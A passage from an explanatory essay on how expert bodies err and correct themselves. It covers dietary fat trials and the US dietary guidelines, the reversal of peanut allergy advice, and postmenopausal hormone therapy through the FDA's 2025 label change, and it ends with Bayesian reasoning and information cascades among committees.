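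The trial had other weaknesses. Patients left the study when they left hospital, so the average follow-up was about 15 months, and only a quarter stayed for a year or more. Arteries take decades to clog, so a diet that works slowly could easily have shown no benefit in that time. The autopsy results, which seemed to show more heart attacks in the corn oil group, cover only 149 of the 295 autopsies because the other files are missing.

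The Sydney Diet Heart Study was much smaller but had longer follow-up. Between 1966 and 1973 its investigators assigned 458 men who had recently had a heart attack or a similar episode either to a diet rich in safflower oil or to no particular diet. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2013) recovered these data too, in *Use of dietary linoleic acid for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*. In the safflower group 17.6% of the men died (about 39), compared with 11.8% of the others (about 28). With so few deaths, the true effect could plausibly be anything from no increase in risk to more than a doubling.

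The Sydney investigators had reported the extra deaths in 1978 but had not said how many in each group were from heart disease. Researchers who later pooled the trials were counting heart deaths, so they could not include the Sydney trial. The unfavourable result was in print for 35 years, but the calculations that guideline committees relied on did not include it.

A third trial tested the advice to eat less fat of every kind. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, assigned 48,835 women past menopause either to a low-fat diet or to their usual one. Women in the low-fat group attended 18 group sessions in the first year and aimed to get only 20% of their calories from fat. They missed that target but cut fat's share of their calories by about eight percentage points, according to *Dietary Fats and Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases*. The first results, published in 2006,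 showed that the two groups had the same rates of heart disease and stroke after an average of 8.1 years.

The diet may have helped somewhat against cancer. *Weight loss, diet composition and breast cancer incidence and outcome* reports that the low-fat group had 8% fewer breast cancers, a difference that could be due to chance, and fewer deaths among the women who developed the disease. But the trial was a large, long test of whether eating less fat protects the heart, and the result was clearly negative. It is much weaker evidence about saturated fat, because the women cut back on all fats, including the vegetable oils that were supposed to replace butter.

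### The limits on total fat and cholesterol

The guidelines had already raised their ceiling on total fat from 30% to 35% of calories in 2005, and the 2010 edition, the first after the trial, kept that limit. The next edition dropped the advice to limit total fat in January 2016, about ten years after the trial. Even then, an appendix still listed the old range of 20 to 35%, so a dietitian who looked up the numbers could reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed.

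The same edition dropped the daily limit of 300 milligrams of cholesterol. Its advisory committee had found no appreciable relationship between the cholesterol people eat and the cholesterol in their blood, since the liver makes most of the body's cholesterol and tends to make less when people eat more. Keys had already argued in the 1950s that cholesterol in food mattered little. In 1999, about 16 years before the limit was dropped, a large study of American health professionals found no more heart disease among healthy people who ate an egg a day.

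The departments withdrew the numerical limit but confusingly kept telling people to eat as little cholesterol as possible, advice that would make little sense if cholesterol in food were harmless. The evidence justified dropping a precise limit, but it did not prove that eating cholesterol has no effect. In 2019, a pooled analysis of six American cohorts found somewhat more heart disease among people who ate more cholesterol.

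### Saturated fat

The limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat is still in force, and researchers still disagree about it. Reviewers reach different conclusions depending on which trials they pool.

| Analysis | Trials pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2015 | 15 trials of eating less saturated fat | 17% fewer cardiovascular events; no clear effect on deaths |
| Ramsden and colleagues, 2016 | Five trials of replacing it with oils rich in linoleic acid | No clear effect on heart deaths (estimate 13% higher; plausible range 17% lower to 54% higher) |
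| American Heart Association, 2017 | Four trials of replacing it with polyunsaturated fat | 29% less coronary heart disease |

Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence, and both sides usually cite its work on saturated fat. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* notes that the WHO used the 2015 review for its guidelines. That review found a 17% reduction in a combined count of heart attacks, strokes and other events. If eight people in a hundred would otherwise have had such an event during the trial, that means one or two fewer. Cochrane's 2020 update put the reduction at 21%, according to *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health*. The update left out the Minnesota trial because the reviewers wanted trials in which people had followed the diet for at least two years.

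Critics think this benefit is fragile. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health* points out that it lost statistical significance when the Cochrane team counted only the trials whose participants actually ate less saturated fat. That is awkward for defenders of the limit, since a real effect should be stronger in those trials. But leaving out trials makes any estimate less precise, so the loss of significance does not show that the effect is zero.

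The American Heart Association's more favourable result depends on two trials that its critics reject. One, in two Finnish mental hospitals, did not randomise individual patients. In the other, from Oslo, the men on the experimental diet received sardines canned in cod liver oil and advice to eat more fruit and vegetables. The association excluded the Minnesota trial as too short and the Sydney trial because its margarine probably contained trans fats. Each of these decisions is defensible, but it is uncomfortable that each side's decisions nearly always favour the conclusion it already held.

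Defenders also rely on observational studies, which follow far more people for far longer. *Saturated Fatty Acids and Cardiovascular Disease* cites a pooled analysis in which people who got 5% of their calories from linoleic acid instead of saturated fat had 9% fewer coronary events and 13% fewer coronary deaths. HHS and USDA's document raises a good objection. Several of these studies began after the public had been hearing for years that vegetable oil was healthy, and the people who switched often followed other health advice too, smoking less and exercising more. Official advice can therefore produce evidence in its own favour, because the people who follow it would have been healthier anyway.

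The best argument for the limit is that saturated fat raises LDL, the form in which most cholesterol travels in the blood, and that drugs that lower LDL, such as statins, prevent heart attacks. *Top 10 dietary strategies for atherosclerotic cardiovascular risk reduction* adds that the trials may have been too short to show an effect on deaths, and that people who replace saturated fat with white bread and sugar should not expect to benefit. In a reply to the Minnesota reanalysis, Walter Willett of Harvard, the best-known defender of the advice, credited the move towards polyunsaturated fat with much of the benefit from changes in the American diet, and warned that reversing those changes "would almost certainly result in great harm".

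Replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat probably prevents some heart attacks, but no trial has shown that it helps people live longer. This evidence is enough to justify recommending the swap, though not to call the matter settled. No trial has shown that 10% of calories is the right limit for saturated fat.

### Peanuts

Health authorities also issued advice on peanut allergy before anyone had good evidence for it, but they reversed it much more cleanly. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until the age of three. British officials had issued similar advice in 1998. The reasoning was that early exposure to a food might sensitise a young immune system to it, but nobody had tested this in a trial of peanuts.

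Peanut allergy became more common among American children over the following years, though it was already rising before the advice. In 2008 the Academy withdrew the recommendation, saying it had no convincing evidence that delay protected anyone. The same year, George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain, where babies rarely ate peanuts, with those in Israel, where peanut snacks are a common baby food. About 1.85% of the British children were allergic to peanuts, against 0.17% of the Israeli children. The two groups had similar ancestry but differed in many other ways.

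Lack's team then ran a controlled trial called LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy). They recruited 640 infants between four and eleven months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, and excluded those who already reacted strongly to peanut on a skin test. They asked half the families to feed their child peanut regularly and the other half to avoid it until the child was five. They then gave the children peanut under supervision to see who was allergic. The results, published in 2015, showed that 17.2% of the avoidance group were allergic, compared with 3.2% of the group that ate peanut. Among infants like these, the old advice would have caused about 14 allergies for every hundred children whose parents followed it.

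Within months of the trial's publication, medical societies in several countries endorsed feeding peanut early to high-risk infants. In January 2017 an expert panel sponsored by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, told American parents to start infants with severe eczema or egg allergy on peanut as early as four to six months, after an allergy test. This was the opposite of the advice in 2000, and it came less than two years after the trial was published.

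Later data are mostly encouraging. Gabryszewski and colleagues (2025) examined the medical records of young American children and found that peanut allergy diagnoses fell by more than 40% after the new advice, from 0.79% to 0.45%. They did not know what the children had eaten, so other causes could have contributed. In Melbourne, where far more parents had begun to feed their babies peanuts, Soriano and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller fall, from 3.1% to 2.6%, which could be due to chance.

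The peanut question was much easier to settle than the one about fat. An allergy shows up within five years, whereas heart disease can take 50. Doctors can confirm an allergy in an afternoon by feeding the child some peanut, and a baby who avoids peanuts does not have to replace a third of its calories. The paediatricians also made their correction easier by withdrawing the old advice in 2008, before they knew what should replace it. For the next seven years their official position was that they did not know whether delay helped, so they had no rule to defend when the trial came out.

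### The five-year cycle and the 2017 review

US law requires a new edition of the *Dietary Guidelines* every five years. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, describes the usual process. USDA and HHS choose the topics and appoint an advisory committee of 10 to 20 outside experts from public nominations. Members need an advanced degree in nutrition or a related field and more than ten years of experience in at least one of the topics. They review the evidence for about two years and then submit a report. The departments write the guidelines themselves and do not have to follow the committee's advice.

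A fixed cycle guarantees that somebody will review the advice, but not that they will change it. The low-fat trial came out early enough to inform the 2010 edition, which still kept the ceiling on total fat. The entry requirements may be part of the reason, because most people with ten years' experience in nutrition research have spent those years working within the existing advice, and some helped to write it.

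After a dispute over the 2015 edition, Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole process, and they published two reports in 2017. The first concluded that the departments' selection of committee members was thoughtful and lawful, but that its lack of transparency could make people doubt the committee's integrity (Agri-Pulse, 2017). The second, *Redesigning the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), proposed replacing the single advisory committee with three bodies: a standing group to plan across several editions and decide which topics needed attention, a scientific committee to interpret the evidence, and panels of specialists to advise on technical questions (Agri-Pulse, 2017). It also recommended that outside experts check the evidence reviews and that the departments publicly explain any part of the committee's conclusions that they did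 not adopt.

Both sides of the fat dispute found support in the National Academies' review. Food Processing's *Dietary Guidelines Process Is Biased* (2017) emphasised the finding that the process could not adapt to changes such as the spread of chronic disease. O'Hara, in *National Academies' review of dietary guidelines process acknowledges its strong science base*, stressed that the guidelines rested on solid scientific methods. The reviewers examined the process without reopening the question of fat, so neither side could fairly claim that they had ruled on it.

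The departments adopted the recommendations that made their existing process more open. In 2020 they published their reasons for rejecting two of the committee's proposals. The 2025 committee posted its research protocols in advance, presented its findings at seven public meetings, and had outside experts review its work. But the departments kept the single committee, so still no standing group watched for important evidence between editions. The departments could also ignore the requirement to explain why they departed from the committee's advice, as the next edition showed.

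### The 2025–2030 guidelines

The 2025 Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee (2024) submitted its report in December 2024, after 22 months of work. The Trump administration took office the following month and issued its guidelines on 7 January 2026. By HHS and USDA's own count, these fully adopted 14 of the committee's 56 recommendations, partly adopted 12 and rejected 30. Many of the rejected recommendations were minor, such as finding a better name for "Other Vegetables", but some were central, including the advice to replace butter with vegetable oil, choose low-fat dairy products and eat less red meat.

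The administration's main stated objection was that the committee had viewed every question through a "health equity lens", considering race, culture and income while it was still weighing the science. It hired nine outside scientists through federal contracts to write new reviews. Critics of the old advice helped write this new official account of the evidence. Christopher Ramsden, who had led the recovery of the Minnesota and Sydney data, compiled the final document, and Daisy Zamora, his co-author on both papers, was one of the nine.

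The new document makes a reasonable objection to earlier editions' heavy reliance on observational studies and blood cholesterol, but it applies its own standard unevenly. It treats minimally processed food as healthy by default, and demands strong causal evidence, ideally from randomised trials, for any advice that could favour processed food instead. This rule favours butter over corn oil. Yet the document admits that its case against highly processed food comes mostly from observational studies. It should not rely on such studies there while dismissing them when they favour vegetable oil.

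CSPI also complains that the new reviewers worked without public meetings or public comment, and that seven of the nine had ties to companies or trade groups that sell beef, pork, dairy or high-protein products. In a letter that CSPI (2026) published in February, doctors and researchers added that the reviewers had not searched the literature systematically, which makes bias more likely. HHS and USDA reply that two independent experts checked each review, and the departments published the reviewers' interests. Industry ties were also common on the 2020 committee, where Mialon and colleagues (2022) found that 19 of the 20 members had links to food or drug companies.

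In August 2026 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which promotes plant-based diets, sued to have the guidelines withdrawn. Its *Physicians Sue Government to Withdraw Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026) calls the nine scientists a "Secret Panel" of industry insiders. Whatever the court decides, a new government replacing a committee's report is different from the committee correcting itself, even where the new advice is better.

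The guidelines still kept the 10% limit on saturated fat, although the government's own new evidence document concludes that trials give no causal support for such a limit. The food advice also conflicts with the limit. Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, described the guidelines as telling people to eat more sources of saturated fat while limiting it. On a 2,000-calorie diet, the limit allows about 22 grams a day. Three cups of whole milk, to meet the dairy recommendation, and one tablespoon of butter for cooking contain about 21 grams. That leaves about one gram for all other food that day, including steak, which appears at the top of the government's new food pyramid.

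## A correction that overshot: hormone therapy after menopause

Doctors who prescribed hormones after menopause changed their minds much faster than nutrition officials, who kept much of their advice on fat for decades after trials had failed to support it. The doctors had believed, mostly because of observational studies, that hormones protect the heart, and they largely gave up the idea within months of one big trial in 2002. Many then decided that hormones were too dangerous for almost anyone, which the trial had not shown. This second mistake took more than 20 years to correct.

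At menopause, usually around age 50, a woman's ovaries start making much less oestrogen. Hot flushes, night sweats and poor sleep often follow and sometimes last for years, and both sides of the dispute agree that replacing the oestrogen relieves them. Oestrogen taken alone can cause cancer in the lining of the womb, so women who still have a womb also take a progestin, a second hormone that protects it. Women who have had a hysterectomy can take oestrogen by itself.

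### Hormones as heart medicine

Heart disease is much more common in women after menopause than before it, which made oestrogen an obvious possible cause of the difference. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) listed the evidence available in the early 1990s. Hormones improved women's cholesterol and seemed to protect the arteries of monkeys, and observational studies suggested that women who took them had 40 to 50% less heart disease. The most famous of these studies was the Nurses' Health Study, which had sent questionnaires to 121,700 American nurses every two years since 1976.

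In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised all women past menopause to consider taking hormones to prevent disease. More than one in four American women took them in the 1990s (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). No large randomised trial had tested whether hormones prevented heart attacks. When NIH paid for one, some critics called it a waste of money, and others called it unethical because half the women would miss out on the "known benefits" (*Getting It Right*).

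The observational studies were subject to healthy-user bias. Women who took hormones were leaner and better educated than those who did not, smoked less, exercised more and saw doctors more often. Suppose hormones do nothing for the heart, smokers have heart attacks at three times the rate of non-smokers, and 10% of hormone users smoke compared with 30% of non-users. If the rate among non-smokers is 1, the average rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 among users and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 among non-users. Hormone users would have 25% fewer heart attacks solely because fewer of them smoke.

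The first serious warning came in 1998 from a randomised trial called HERS, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study. All 2,763 participants had heart disease. Hormones made no difference to their heart disease overall, and seemed to make it worse in the first year. The American Heart Association responded sensibly, advising against starting hormones to protect women with heart disease and making no firm recommendation for healthy women while it waited for a trial. Elsewhere, the belief that hormones protect the heart survived, but only for healthy women. Some researchers went back to their observational data and found the same early harm in women with heart disease but not in apparently healthy women, so they suspected that the danger was confined to women with heart disease.

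### The 2002 trial

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), the programme that also ran the low-fat diet trial, tested that idea. It recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a womb, and randomly assigned them to take either a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. The trial was due to run until 2005. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, its independent safety board recommended stopping it, because the excess of breast cancers had crossed a preset limit and the pill seemed to be doing more harm than good overall.

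The Writing Group reported most results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference. The hazard ratio for breast cancer was 1.26. In the placebo group, about 30 women in every 10,000 developed breast cancer each year. Multiplying 30 by 1.26 gives about 38, which is eight extra cases per 10,000 women per year. Over 5.2 years that comes to about 42 extra cases per 10,000 women, or one for every 240 women who took the hormone pill. A 26% increase in breast cancer sounds far more frightening than eight extra cases in 10,000, though both describe the same result.

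| Outcome | Hazard ratio | Cases per 10,000 women per year, placebo | Cases per 10,000 women per year, hormones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 30 | 37 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 21 | 29 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 | 8 | 16 | 8 more |
| Breast cancer | 1.26 | 30 | 38 | 8 more |
| Bowel cancer | 0.63 | 16 | 10 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 15 | 10 | 5 fewer |

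(The hazard ratios come from a statistical model that takes account of age and other differences, so multiplying does not always reproduce the last columns exactly.)

Death rates were practically the same in both groups. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.28 both in women who had heart disease at the start and in those who did not, which counted against the idea that only women with existing heart disease were at risk. The pill lowered LDL cholesterol by almost 13%, but as in the Minnesota diet trial, better cholesterol did not mean fewer heart attacks.

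Later data weakened the finding on heart disease. *The Women's Health Initiative Randomized Trials and Clinical Practice* (Manson, Crandall and colleagues, 2024) gives a final hazard ratio of 1.18 for the treatment period, with a plausible range from 0.95 to 1.45, so the increase could be due to chance. The increase in breast cancer persisted, with a hazard ratio of 1.28 after 20 years. Either way, the trial had answered its main question, since it gave healthy women no reason to take this pill to protect their hearts.

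### From women of 63 to women of 50

The women in the trial were 63 on average, and only a third were in their fifties. About 61% had no hot flushes or night sweats when they joined, and only about 12% had moderate or severe ones. The usual patient is about 50 and goes to her doctor because she cannot sleep, so she differs from most of the women in the trial in age, symptoms and reason for taking hormones.

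The Writing Group was partly responsible for the confusion that followed. It wrote that the results were "likely to be generally applicable" to healthy women aged 50 to 79, because it had found no notable differences by age. But heart attacks are rare among women in their fifties, so a trial with only a few thousand of them could easily miss a difference. The group also warned that the trial did not cover short-term treatment of symptoms, and that the results might not apply to lower doses, other hormones or skin patches. These warnings were much less memorable than the news that researchers had stopped a trial because a popular drug was harming women.

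Manson and colleagues later broke down the risks by age. Among women in their fifties, the pill caused a net 12 extra serious illnesses and deaths per 10,000 women per year, after subtracting those it prevented, compared with 38 among women in their seventies. A woman with severe night sweats might reasonably accept the lower risk for a few years, but a woman with no symptoms would be foolish to. The trial's tally left out symptom relief, which was reasonable in a study of disease prevention but made the tally a poor guide for women who wanted treatment for hot flushes.

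Prescriptions fell sharply in every age group. Hersh and colleagues (2004) found that American prescriptions for the pill used in the trial fell by 66% within a year. By 2020, only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65, or roughly one in 20, had a prescription for hormones, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The FDA, which regulates medicines, overgeneralised even further. In 2003 it began to require a boxed warning, its most serious kind, about heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and dementia on all oestrogen products for menopause. These included vaginal creams and tablets, which deliver much lower doses than the pills and which the WHI had never tested. The dementia warning was based on results in women aged 65 and over, among whom the combined pill had roughly doubled the rate, from 22 to 45 cases per 10,000 per year. A later study of women who had joined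 the trial at 50 to 55 found no effect on their thinking and memory.

### A different result for oestrogen alone

The WHI also ran a trial of oestrogen without progestin, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. NIH stopped it early in 2004 because oestrogen increased strokes and did not protect the heart, according to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*.

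The two trials had opposite results for breast cancer deaths. Manson, Aragaki and colleagues (2017), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Long-term All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality*, followed both sets of women for about 18 years. Women who had taken oestrogen alone were 45% less likely to die of breast cancer than women who had taken a placebo. Women who had taken the combined pill were 44% more likely to, although that increase on its own could be due to chance. The difference between the trials was too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The progestin is the most obvious explanation, but the women differed too, since about 40% of those in the oestrogen-only trial had also had their ovaries removed.

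There is good evidence that the combined pill causes breast cancer, but the best trial suggests that oestrogen lowers the risk for women who can take it alone. "Hormone therapy causes breast cancer" is therefore a poor summary of the WHI.

### The timing hypothesis

Some researchers thought the WHI had missed a benefit to the heart because most of its participants started hormones too late. Their timing hypothesis holds that oestrogen helps keep healthy arteries clear but can do harm in older arteries that already contain fatty deposits, for example by making a deposit more likely to rupture. If so, hormones would protect women who start soon after menopause but endanger those who start 20 years later.

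Rossouw and colleagues (2007), in *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, tested this by pooling the two WHI trials. Among women who joined within ten years of menopause, the hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.76, or six fewer cases per 10,000 women per year. Among those who joined 20 or more years after menopause, it was 1.28, or 17 more cases. The hypothesis predicted this pattern, but the trend did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set, and the plausible range for the first group ran from a 50% reduction to a 16% increase. Hormone therapy raised stroke risk regardless of timing. A commentary on NEJM's website for clinicians added that the apparent benefit came mainly from the oestrogen-only trial. This is a problem for the hypothesis because most women still have a womb and cannot safely take oestrogen alone.

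Howard Hodis and colleagues then designed a trial to test timing. ELITE, published in 2016, gave 643 healthy women either oestrogen (with a progesterone gel for those who had a womb) or a placebo. Some were less than six years past menopause and others at least ten. The team used ultrasound to track thickening of the carotid artery wall in the neck, an early sign of artery disease. Oestrogen slowed the thickening in the first group but not in the second. This is the best experimental support for the timing hypothesis, but the trial was far too small to measure any effect on heart attacks, and scans of the heart's own arteries showed no difference. An earlier trial, KEEPS, had given hormones to 727 recently menopausal women and found no effect on artery wall thickness. Artery wall thickness is also indirect evidence, like the cholesterol levels that misled doctors in the 1990s.

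Deaths are harder to misread. In the 2017 follow-up, women in their fifties who took hormones were 31% less likely to die during the treatment period than those on a placebo. Over the full 18 years the gap shrank to 11%, which could be due to chance. Across all ages, death rates were nearly the same, at 27.1% for women who had taken hormones and 27.6% for the others.

Studies of ordinary patients have not settled the question either. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* argues for the timing hypothesis and cites pooled trials in which younger women on hormones had 32% fewer heart events. But *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2024), a Swedish study that used national registers to imitate a trial, linked combined pills to more heart disease among women in their fifties.

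The timing hypothesis may well be right, at least for oestrogen alone, but nobody has proved it, and a decisive trial would have to be very large. If 20 in every 10,000 women in their fifties develop heart disease each year and hormones cut this by a quarter, then by the standard formula a trial needs about 380 cases in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would mean following more than 40,000 women for five years. The two WHI trials together had fewer than 9,000 women in that age group.

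### The nurses' data, analysed again

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008), Hernán, Alonso and colleagues found that whether the Nurses' Health Study showed a benefit from hormones depended on how the data were analysed. This suggests that healthy-user bias was not the whole explanation for the first mistake. If it were, the benefit should have appeared in every analysis, since the hormone users were still healthier women. The team included leading researchers from the Nurses' Health Study and JoAnn Manson, who worked on the WHI.

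Earlier analyses had compared nurses who were currently taking hormones with nurses who were not. A nurse who started hormones just after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next could be counted as a non-user. The nurses recorded as users were therefore mostly women who had already come through the early months of treatment safely, and those were the months when harm in HERS was greatest.

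Hernán and colleagues instead treated the data as a series of imitation trials. At each point they compared eligible women who started hormones with those who did not, and kept every woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped. The protective effect largely disappeared. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 among women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 among the others. These figures are imprecise, and each could be due to chance, but they are close to the WHI's. The researchers concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement between the two studies.

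The nurses' data contained roughly the right answer all along, and much of the error came from comparing the wrong groups. The randomised trial was reliable for the women and the pill it tested, and people went wrong mainly when they applied its results to other women or other treatments. The usual lesson, that observational studies are untrustworthy and randomised trials are reliable, is therefore too simple.

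### Why the second mistake lasted

It is easier to frighten people away from a treatment than to bring them back, and the reassuring results on hormone therapy attracted much less notice than the alarm of 2002. *The 2017 Women's Health Initiative study and use of hormone therapy* examined medical records in Taiwan and found that the long-term mortality results had no demonstrable effect on how many middle-aged women used hormones. The records cover a single health system, however, and a finding of "no effect on deaths" gives women little reason to take a drug.

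The reversal also stopped some of the research that might have qualified it. *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* (Vickers, Martin and Meade, 2007) describes a British-led trial of long-term hormone use that closed in 2002, after the WHI results, with about a quarter of its planned participants recruited. Critics in the 1990s had called a trial unethical because half the women would be denied hormones, but after 2002 a new trial looked unethical because it would expose women to them.

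Meanwhile the boxed warning kept frightening patients. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, told Perrone that he would spend half an hour explaining the treatment to patients, who would then read the warning on the packet and "just get scared". By then, medical guidelines generally supported hormones for a limited period in younger women with symptoms and no special risks. The FDA took 18 years after the 2007 reanalysis to change the warning. For vaginal products the delay was longer and harder to excuse, because the WHI had never provided evidence against them.

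### The FDA changes the label

On 10 November 2025 the US health department, HHS, announced that the FDA would remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning on menopausal hormones. Oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body would keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. The new labels would advise women to start such products before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

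Fleischman's college had good reason to welcome this, and so did Manson, who thought that a single warning for everyone "scares everyone away" and that doctors could now pay more attention to age and individual risk. The critics objected mainly to the process. In July the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, had invited a dozen experts to discuss hormones. Nearly all of them supported hormone use, and many prescribed hormones in private practice or consulted for drug companies. Makary did not convene one of the FDA's standing advisory committees, whose meetings he described as "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, replied that scientists should have examined the research at a public FDA meeting. Zuckerman is right, because after 22 years a few more months would have done little harm, and a committee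 might have stopped the department from overstating its case.

HHS said that the WHI had found a "statistically non-significant" increase in breast cancer. That was arguable in 2002, when the result was borderline, but follow-up data have shown a statistically significant increase for years. HHS also dismissed the trial's formulation as no longer in common use. In the same announcement, it approved a generic version of Premarin, the oestrogen in both WHI trials, and called Premarin "widely used".

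Its claims about prevention are more worrying. According to HHS, women who start early may cut their risk of heart disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. Observational studies had suggested almost the same figure for heart disease before 2002. The law firm Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* notes that none of the studies cited in support of the decision was a large, randomised, placebo-controlled trial. Manson favoured the new label but told Perrone that the evidence for these wider benefits was less conclusive than Makary had suggested.

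The FDA approved the first six revised labels in early 2026, after 29 companies had submitted changes. Miller (2026), in *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action*, reported that by September demand for hormone patches had exceeded supply and the agency was working with manufacturers to increase production. Three more patches got new labels on 30 October. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reported that warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the label. In November, Ungar (2026), in *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, described a growing consensus that women should get treatment for their symptoms rather than endure them.

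That consensus does not extend to prevention. The 2024 review by Manson and colleagues supports hormones for troublesome symptoms in women under 60 who have no medical reason to avoid them, but not for preventing heart disease, dementia or any other chronic illness. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that HHS funds, recommended against using either oestrogen alone or the combined treatment for prevention. A 52-year-old American woman who has no symptoms and wants to protect her heart can therefore get opposite answers from HHS and the panel it funds.

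## How groups of experts settle on a wrong answer, and how often they do

Most of the officials and doctors who were wrong about airborne transmission, dietary fat and hormones were competent people trying to get the answer right. Competent people can still go wrong together if they follow rules that exclude good evidence, copy one another without realising how little anyone knows, or drop a promising idea after a run of unlucky results. Economists and philosophers have modelled these mistakes mathematically, and medical researchers have tried to measure how often established views turn out to be wrong and how long people go on defending them.

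### Evidence that the rules leave out

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its simplest form it is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. A finding that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

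Suppose a committee thinks there is a 1% chance that a common solvent damages the kidneys. Five independent studies then come out, each with a result that is three times as likely if the solvent is harmful as if it is harmless. None is a randomised trial, because no ethics board would let researchers give people a suspected poison.

| Studies counted | Odds that the solvent is harmful | Probability |
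|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| Four | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| Five | 243 to 99, or about 2.5 to 1 | 71% |

A committee that admits only randomised trials will still put the odds at 1 to 99 after all five studies, or even fifty like them. Excluding a study has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means that it contains no information. Hardly anyone on the committee would defend that claim about a particular study if asked.

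Committees can also reach this result without any formal rule. Each study in the example raises the probability from 1% to no more than 3%, so a committee that judges each one separately, starting from 1% each time, will dismiss all five.

A committee that distrusts such studies can give them less weight. If it thinks each result is only 1.5 times likelier when the solvent is harmful, five of them multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the probability to 7%. That is far too low to certify the solvent as harmful, but high enough to justify replacing it if kidney damage would cost 20 times as much as the replacement. With the original ratio of three, two studies would justify replacing the solvent, and seven would make the committee 95% sure that it is harmful.

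This multiplication assumes that the studies are independent. If all five have the same flaw, the other four add very little to the first. The observational studies of hormones agreed largely because they shared flaws, so doctors who insisted on a randomised trial were right. The evidence for airborne transmission, by contrast, came from a choir rehearsal, a quarantine hotel and an air duct between animal cages, each with different weaknesses. A rule based only on the type of study cannot distinguish these two situations.

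The same problem affects agreement among experts, including AI systems. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that AI agents that appear independent may share the same underlying model and training data, and therefore the same errors. Agreement among ten such agents may be little better evidence than one agent's answer.

### Information cascades

Experts often see what their colleagues have decided without seeing all the evidence behind it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people in this position can reach a wrong answer by copying one another. This copying, called an informational cascade, begins when someone's best choice is to follow the people who decided earlier, whatever their own evidence suggests.

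Suppose national committees decide one after another whether to recommend a new screening test. At the outset, the test is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each committee has some private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. It knows what the earlier committees decided but not what evidence they had. If the arguments on both sides are equally strong, it tosses a coin.

Suppose that the test is in fact useful.

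1. The first committee has only its own evidence to go on, so it is right with probability 0.7.
2. The second committee can work out what evidence the first one had. If its own evidence agrees, it makes the same decision. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and it tosses a coin.
3. The chance that both are right is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595. The chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they disagree.
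4. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third committee is in the same position as the first. The process starts again with the same probabilities.
5. If the first two agree, the third committee follows them whatever its own evidence, and so does every committee after it.

A cascade will almost certainly start eventually, and the chance that it will be wrong is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%.

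Step 5 is surprising. Suppose the first two committees recommended the test and the third has evidence against it. The third committee's evidence cancels out the first's. That leaves the second committee, which probably had favourable evidence but may have tossed a coin. The third committee should therefore be about 57% confident that the test is useful, so it recommends the test. The fourth committee realises that the third would have recommended the test whatever its evidence showed, so it learns nothing from the third's decision and recommends the test for the same reason.

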